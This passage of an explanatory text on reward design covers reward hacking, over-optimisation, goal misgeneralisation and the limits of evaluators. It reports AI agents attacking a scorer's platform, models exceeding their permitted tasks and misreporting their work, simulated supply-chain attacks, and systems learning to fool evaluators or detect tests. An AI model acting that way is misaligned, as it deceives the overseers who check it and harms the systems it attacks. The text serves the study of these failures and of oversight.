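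Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a similar failure in a small artificial task. They prove that, with unlimited data and error-free preferences based on regret, the final policy does at least as well as the reference policy, but it may not be optimal.

The method was tested on four simulated tasks whose original rewards lead to reward hacking: setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, merging traffic onto a motorway and watering tomatoes on a grid. In the tomato task, the original reward also gives the robot credit for standing at a sprinkler that makes the tomatoes look watered.

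After two corrections, the repaired rewards led to better policies than every alternative method in three tasks and matched the best alternative in the traffic task. When the researchers repeated the comparison with nine random seeds, no alternative was significantly better in any task. One alternative learned a reward for the tomato task from scratch. After 1,800 preferences, the learned reward still rewarded the robot for being in a tomato cell instead of for watering a new tomato, so the robot stayed at one plant.

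A program that knew the true reward supplied all these preferences, with some random errors. Each round used 361 preferences for the tomato and traffic tasks, 1,521 for the insulin task and 6,241 for the pandemic task. At ten seconds per preference, two rounds of the pandemic task would take a person about 35 hours. In the tomato task, doubling the noise in the preferences made the results worse, and replacing the original reward with a random one made the method fail. The method is therefore a way to improve a reward that is already partly right.

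In the insulin task, the repaired reward worked when the researchers trained new policies for about as long as they had during the repair, but with much longer training the patient's health eventually got worse. The researchers advise training for the same number of steps as in the repair. A designer who wants to train for longer should collect more preferences during training.

### When a stronger learner finds new policies

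A ranking that is good enough for one learner can fail for a better one. In the earlier example, a language model's excellent answers to a hard question start out far rarer than its decent ones. Suppose a reward model gives both kinds of answer a reward of 1, instead of giving the decent ones 0.7.

With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, this mistake barely matters, because even the correct reward leads mostly to decent answers. At β = 0.03, the correct reward leads to 88% excellent answers, while the faulty one leads to almost none. An error of the same size in the reward for the worst answers, such as giving useless answers 0.3, would leave the 88% unchanged. Errors in the rewards for the best outcomes matter more as training gets stronger.

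In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents on nine faulty rewards across four environments and varied the agents' capability, for example through larger networks or longer training. More capable agents often earned more training reward but did worse on the true objective, and the drop was sometimes abrupt. In the traffic task, the training reward was the average speed of the vehicles, and the smaller networks learned to merge. Networks above a certain size learned to block the slip road, so that cars already on the motorway could drive fast while the others waited. A designer extrapolating from the smaller networks would have expected further improvement.

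In another study from that year, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a smoother decline in language models. They used one large reward model in place of people's true preferences and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised language models against the imitations and measured d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For reinforcement learning, the true reward roughly followed the curve

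true reward = d(a − b ln d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. For best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the curve was d(a − bd). In both cases the true reward rises, peaks and then falls, while the score from the imitation goes on rising.

Setting the slope of the first curve to zero gives a − b ln d − b = 0, so the peak is at

d = exp(a/b − 1)

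and its height is b · d. With a = 1 and b = 0.4 (illustrative values), the true reward peaks at 1.8 when d is 4.5, and is back to zero at 12.2. A better reward model with b = 0.3 moves the peak to 3.1 at a distance of 10.3. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore allow much more training.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton also found that adding a KL penalty worked much like stopping early and did not raise the true reward available at a given distance from the starting model. Unlike Pan and colleagues, they found that the larger of the two language models they compared did not over-optimise sooner than the smaller one. Capability may matter less when the learner stays close to a starting model. Both studies used systems far weaker than current ones, so designers can't reuse their thresholds or fitted numbers. Designers can plot their own curve by having people judge a few checkpoints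 at increasing distances.

Some newer work tries to fix the errors that matter most to a strong learner. In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that over-optimisation comes mainly from the reward's failure to distinguish excellent answers from merely great ones. They use a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks one by one, and refine it by comparing pairs of strong answers. A criterion such as "answers the question" can't separate two good medical answers, but "says which symptoms need urgent care" might. They report that this substantially reduced over-optimisation. A rubric still has to come from examples, so it may lack a criterion for a trick that no example contains.

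Recent agents have found such tricks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the developer platform Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and that their main aim seemed to be finding out how the test's scorer worked. Because this happened in an evaluation, it doesn't show what a training reward had taught the agents, but it is a reason to include attacking the scorer among the policies that systems this capable could reach.

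Outcomes already on the list can also become more common. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether models would carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in a simulation, and Mint reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was more likely to do so than two earlier models. With OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off, the rates were 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026).

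These cases fit the theoretical result that almost any simplified reward is hackable. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* concludes from this result that a reward must meet demanding standards to be safe to optimise. Designers should repeat the listing, ranking and scoring whenever they enlarge the network, extend the training or give the system new tools.

### Deciding whether to stop, revise or discard

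When a policy fails a test, an earlier checkpoint may be good enough. If the objective rose and then fell during training, the designer can stop training and return to the checkpoint where the objective peaked. The designer should test that checkpoint again on new episodes, because the best of fifty noisy measurements is probably partly due to luck.

If no checkpoint is acceptable, the designer has to find out whether the reward is at fault. The designer can compare the bad policy's return with that of a better policy, written by hand or taken from a demonstration. If the bad policy has the higher return, the reward ranks them wrongly and needs revising. If the better policy has the higher return, the learner failed to find it, and more guidance or exploration may help. After any revision, the designer should recheck all the pairs of policies compared earlier, since a new weight can correct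 the ranking of one pair and reverse that of another.

The last option is to discard the policy. The ranking should include "do not deploy" from the start, just as it includes the parked car and the robot that stays in the depot. The best policy that training has produced may still rank below using nothing or keeping the current system.

OpenAI faced this choice in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back, and sometimes misreported what it had done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The Wall Street Journal's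 original report did not identify those evaluations.

The model had also become less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task gets hard, according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Mint describes a choice between making the model more persistent and making sure it did nothing unsafe or unauthorised. A reward for finishing tasks could make a model both more persistent and more likely to overstep, because asking for permission risks leaving a task unfinished. But the press accounts don't describe the training reward, so outsiders can't tell whether it ranked overstepping too high or training failed for another reason.

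An indifference point can make this kind of decision explicit. Suppose a new model finishes 5 more tasks in every 100 than its predecessor, but exceeds its authority on 2 more in every 1,000. Releasing it is better only if one overstep is less bad than 25 finished tasks are good. That might be true if the overstep is editing the wrong file, but not if it is breaking into another company's computers.

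The designer also needs enough test runs to estimate how often the learner seriously oversteps. If the acceptable rate is one in 1,000, a few hundred runs without a serious overstep are weak evidence that the learner meets it. The designer needs about 3,000 such runs to be 95% confident that the rate is below the limit, and the result applies only to tasks like those tested.

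## What a reward specification cannot settle

A designer can rank the likely outcomes correctly, write a reward that expresses the ranking, test it carefully, and still end up with a bad policy. This can happen because training depends on more than the ranking, the training data may not distinguish the intended goal from another, and whoever judges the results may be unable to see what matters.

### The same ranking can produce different policies

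In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) leaves open the question of when two rewards that rank all policies identically will also produce similar trained policies. He notes that rescaling and potential-based shaping both preserve the ranking but affect training differently. Rescaling sometimes makes no difference to which policies training tends to produce, whereas shaping often speeds up learning and changes the policy the learner has reached after a fixed number of updates.

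Suppose the delivery robot can serve a near house, for a reward of 1, or a far house, for a reward of 10. It keeps an estimate of the return from each choice, starts both estimates at 0, and always takes the choice with the higher estimate. If it tries the near house first, its estimate for that house rises above 0, so it never visits the far house.

| Reward | Near house | Far house | Where the robot settles |
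|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 10 | Near house |
| Multiplied by ten | 10 | 100 | Near house |
| Shaped | −4 | 5 | Far house |

The shaping uses a potential of 5 at the depot and 0 once the episode ends, which subtracts 5 from both returns. The near house's return is now below the robot's starting estimate of 0 for the far house, so the robot tries the far house next and stays with it. Shaping moved the returns relative to the starting estimates, whereas rescaling left the order of the estimates unchanged. This fits Wiewiora's proof that shaping has the same effect as changing the starting estimates. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against assuming the same equivalence for every learning rule or for neural networks, so the proof doesn't answer Turner's question for most current systems.

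Rescaling also matters when there is a KL penalty. Multiplying every reward by 10/3 has the same effect on the best policy as lowering β from 0.1 to 0.03. In the earlier example with excellent, decent and useless answers, this raises the share of excellent answers from 0.7% to 88%, although the order of policies by expected reward stays the same.

Even a stricter condition on the reward doesn't determine which policy training will find. Suppose a designer adds only rewards that leave the best policies unchanged, whatever the original reward was. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that any such addition preserves the whole ranking of policies. If the original reward is zero everywhere, all policies tie for best. They must still tie after the addition, so the addition gives every policy the same return and can't reorder any pair. The shaping in the two-house example meets this condition, but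 it still changed which house the robot served.

Shaping can also make the discount factor irrelevant. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows this for a reward like Devidze's, which penalises every action except the best ones. The delivery robot with γ = 0.8 waited in the depot because its original reward came too late to count for much. Under the shaped reward, computed without discounting, waiting immediately loses 10 points and setting off loses none, so the robot sets off even with γ = 0.8.

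The ranking was already right for both robots, so a more accurate one would not have helped. The designer can train on several rewards that share the ranking and compare the results, but changing the training method may be simpler. For example, if the first robot had to try each house once before settling on one, it would serve the far house under all three rewards.

### Whether a reward is a goal

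In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner makes the stronger claim that both steps of a plan described by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, are extremely hard and that neither is necessary. The first step is to develop an objective that captures what people want, and the second is to build a system that internalises that objective and pursues nothing else.

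In his account, reward is a source of updates. Rewarding a robot for putting away rubbish strengthens whatever computation in its network led to that action. The policy gradient formula supports this description because reward enters it only through the advantage, which sets the size and direction of each change. The formula does not require the network to represent the reward or aim at it.

Turner compares this to training a dog to stand on its hind legs. The trainer might first give a treat whenever the dog lifts its front paws, even though lifted paws aren't the goal. A dog that maximised treats under this rule would bob up and down all day, but the rule works because the trainer changes it once the dog has learned the first step. Turner also quotes a colleague, David Udell, who says parents can encourage things in a child that they wouldn't want a highly capable adult to pursue.

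Turner is 95% confident that any grader can be fooled by plans that have nothing to do with what it was meant to measure. He would rather researchers learn to predict which motives a series of rewards will produce.

Turner's main evidence comes from people. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade, for example, isn't trying to activate his brain's reward system. Turner also describes a woman with chronic pain who had a brain electrode that she could control with a button. The stimulation was so pleasurable that she spent whole days pressing the button and neglected her family. Turner uses the case to show that the human reward system isn't safe to maximise, but it also shows that a person can start pursuing reward for its own sake once they can get it directly. A more capable AI system is more likely to find a way to get reward directly.

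People who want an objective that is safe when maximised can accept Turner's account of the updates. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, compares that account to quantum mechanics, and compares the idea that training pushes a network towards high reward to Newtonian mechanics. The simpler theory is less accurate but easier to reason with, provided people know where it fails. Filan's argument for reasoning about optima relies on the simpler theory. An objective that is safe at its optimum also guards against a system that does come to pursue its reward, though Turner thinks reward is unlikely to become any system's main aim.

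There is some evidence of systems aiming at the scoring itself. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of language models reasoning about whether they are in training or a test, and about what the likely grader would score highest. METR also found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Neither result shows that these systems ultimately value a high score.

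Part of the dispute depends on how strong the optimiser is. A flaw in the grader does no harm while the learner is too weak to find it, and a system cannot aim for a high score until it knows something about the scoring. Turner argues that designers should concentrate on the early and middle stages of training, because a superintelligent system could block its own updates or set its own rewards. The reward would then only have to work on a fairly weak learner. But this helps only if early training has already produced the right motives, which is hard to verify.

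Specifying a reward does not settle whether a network will adopt the goal that the reward describes. This question arises even for small networks that could never outwit a grader.

### When two goals earn the same reward

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. This is **goal misgeneralisation**, in which a system remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training. The reward was correct, but going to the coin and going to its usual place earned the same return in every training level, so the reward could not distinguish between them.

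Brown and Young (2026) studied this systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using small agents in mazes. Each training maze contained one object of a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching it earned 1 point, and every other move lost 0.1. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and another 96 trained on one object and then a second, with three million steps per stage. The researchers then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, testing 276 pairs for 100 episodes each. Some objects had a colour or shape that none of these agents had seen in training.

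An agent trained on red crosses could have learned to look for red things, for crosses, or for any object. To find out whether its choices followed a pattern, Brown and Young gave each object a score and used the same formula as for people's choices between clips, with the scores in place of partial returns. If an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, this formula predicts that it will choose A over C 88% of the time. For 89.73% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences about choices they had never faced in training. Shape usually mattered more than colour, so an agent trained on a red cross would tend to choose a blue cross over a red ring.

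Preferences from the first stage also persisted through the second, even for features that the second object lacked. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of training could greatly change the final preferences. The reward used at the end of training therefore didn't determine the goal by itself. This supports Turner's emphasis on early training, at least in simple mazes. Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. Turner wants this kind of prediction, but nobody has shown that the model works for a large language model.

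### Language models that fail outside training

Barzdukas and colleagues produced a more extreme failure in a language model with one billion parameters. They labelled multiple-choice science questions either A or B, with the same questions under both labels. They fine-tuned the model to imitate two characters with equal probability. "Alice" answers A questions correctly and refuses B questions, and "Bob" does the reverse.

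Next, they used reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding the model for correct answers. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions. The model almost always answered as Alice. Before any of this training, it had answered about 65% of the questions correctly, so it had kept most of its ability but no longer used it on B questions. Training on B questions instead had the opposite effect.

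The researchers explain this with a simple model of training, in which each character is a fixed policy with its own parameter. The update is the same as in the earlier example, where each kind of answer had its own parameter. Alice gets more reward than average on A questions and Bob gets less, so Alice's share grows. Their behavior on B questions does not affect the update.

In the model, if two policies earn the same above-average reward, the more common one grows faster. Suppose 30% of replies follow one good policy, 20% follow another, and the rest are useless. Both good policies earn 1 and the useless replies earn 0. By the time the useless replies have fallen to 1%, the shares of the good policies are about 82% and 17%. A small initial lead therefore grows, even if the leading policy is the one that behaves badly outside training. Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem, which has different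 conditions, kept tied outcomes in their original proportions.

The same pattern appeared with larger models, with wrong answers in place of refusals, and with two different question sets in place of the labels. In another version, the questions were dated from 2024 to 2027. After training on 2025 questions, the model did badly on those from 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 questions didn't help with 2027. A designer who keeps retraining a system on recent data could therefore see good results each time even though the system still fails on later data.

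Barzdukas and colleagues planted these policies and say that natural failures may look quite different. Their result shows that such failures are possible but not how common they are. But the labels are less artificial than they seem, because the researchers cite extensive evidence that frontier models can distinguish test environments from real use. The warmth study, in which training on a friendlier tone led to factual errors elsewhere, is a more natural example.

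Better data would help more than a better reward here. If some training levels put the coin elsewhere, going to the usual place earns less reward than going to the coin, but there have to be enough of these levels. If only one level in a hundred has a moved coin, the two policies differ in average reward by 0.01, and in the simple model training shifts toward the better one a hundred times more slowly than if every level had one. The designer also has to know what to vary. Moving a coin is easy to think of, but nobody could list everything that stays constant across a language model's training data. Tests in deliberately unusual situations can find some of the failures that the training data didn't prevent.

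### What the evaluator cannot see

A system's training can also fail because the evaluator gives the wrong answer. In an example of Christiano's, a learner asked for an original picture copies an existing one and makes a few changes. The learner needs only one picture to make the copy, but an evaluator may have to compare the result with every existing picture to detect it. If the learner chooses from a million pictures and the evaluator has time to check a thousand, the evaluator will catch one copy in a thousand. Even an evaluator more intelligent than the learner can give most copies a high score, because it lacks the learner's information about how the picture was made.

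Changing the sizes of the rewards can't stop undetected copying, because any reward calculated from the picture alone gives the same value to an original and to a copy that looks equally original to the evaluator. Collecting more of the evaluator's judgements would only teach a reward model to miss the same copies. Imitating human artists has a similar weakness if a second network judges the imitations, since that network also has to tell copies from originals. A penalty for copying would in practice apply only to copying that the evaluator notices.

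The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that they were right, but no more accurate. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, a system can learn to simulate the evaluator instead of learning to be honest. If the evaluator knows the capital of every country in the training questions, "say what is true" and "say what the evaluator believes" lead to identical answers, so both goals earn the same reward. The answers differ only when the evaluator is wrong, which never happened in training.

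**Transparency.** One remedy is to show the evaluator how the learner produced the picture. If the learner looked up an image in a library, a record of the files it opened would expose the copy. The record would not help if the learner had memorised the image in its parameters during earlier training. *Informed oversight* considers giving the evaluator access to the learner's thought processes, which would let the evaluator use everything the learner knows. But the evaluator would have to understand how the learner's thinking is organised. Che and colleagues had some success in reading a model's confidence from its internal activity, but confidence is a single number that they could train and check against known answers. Recognising one memorised picture among millions is presumably much harder.

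The designer can also train the learner to explain its work, for example by pointing out existing pictures that resemble its own. But a helpful explanation sometimes lowers the picture's score, so the learner has a reason to leave things out. The designer could reward the explanation separately, but the evaluator would then have to judge whether it was complete, which may require finding the copied picture after all. The theorem about simulating the evaluator applies here too, because an honest explanation and one that the evaluator will believe can be identical throughout training. According to press reports, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes misreported what it had done, which is a practical reason not to rely on a model's own account alone.

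**Rare checks.** Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, proposes a way to discourage forbidden actions that are hard to detect. The designer must be able to describe a set of hints, at least one of which would expose the action. For a copied picture, a hint could be the name of one picture to compare it with. Suppose the evaluator picks one of a thousand hints at random and only one would expose the copy. If copying gains the learner 1 point whenever it goes unnoticed, the penalty for a detected copy must exceed 999 points to make copying a loss on average.

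A learner that improves by trial and error would still gain from copying about 999 times for every time it was penalised, so it might learn to copy long before it met the penalty. This is why Saunders also assumes that the learner correctly models the modified reward. That assumption is more plausible for a system that can reason about its training than for a small network in a maze. The designer also has to estimate the chance of detection, because a penalty of 1,000 points is far too small if that chance is one in a million.

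Better data helps with copied pictures only if it includes information the evaluator lacked, such as a record of where each picture came from. It is often easier for the designer to change the task, either by denying the learner access to the picture library or by asking for something easier to check, such as a portrait of a person who has never been photographed or painted. The learner could still take the pose and composition from another picture, and the evaluator might not recognise them.
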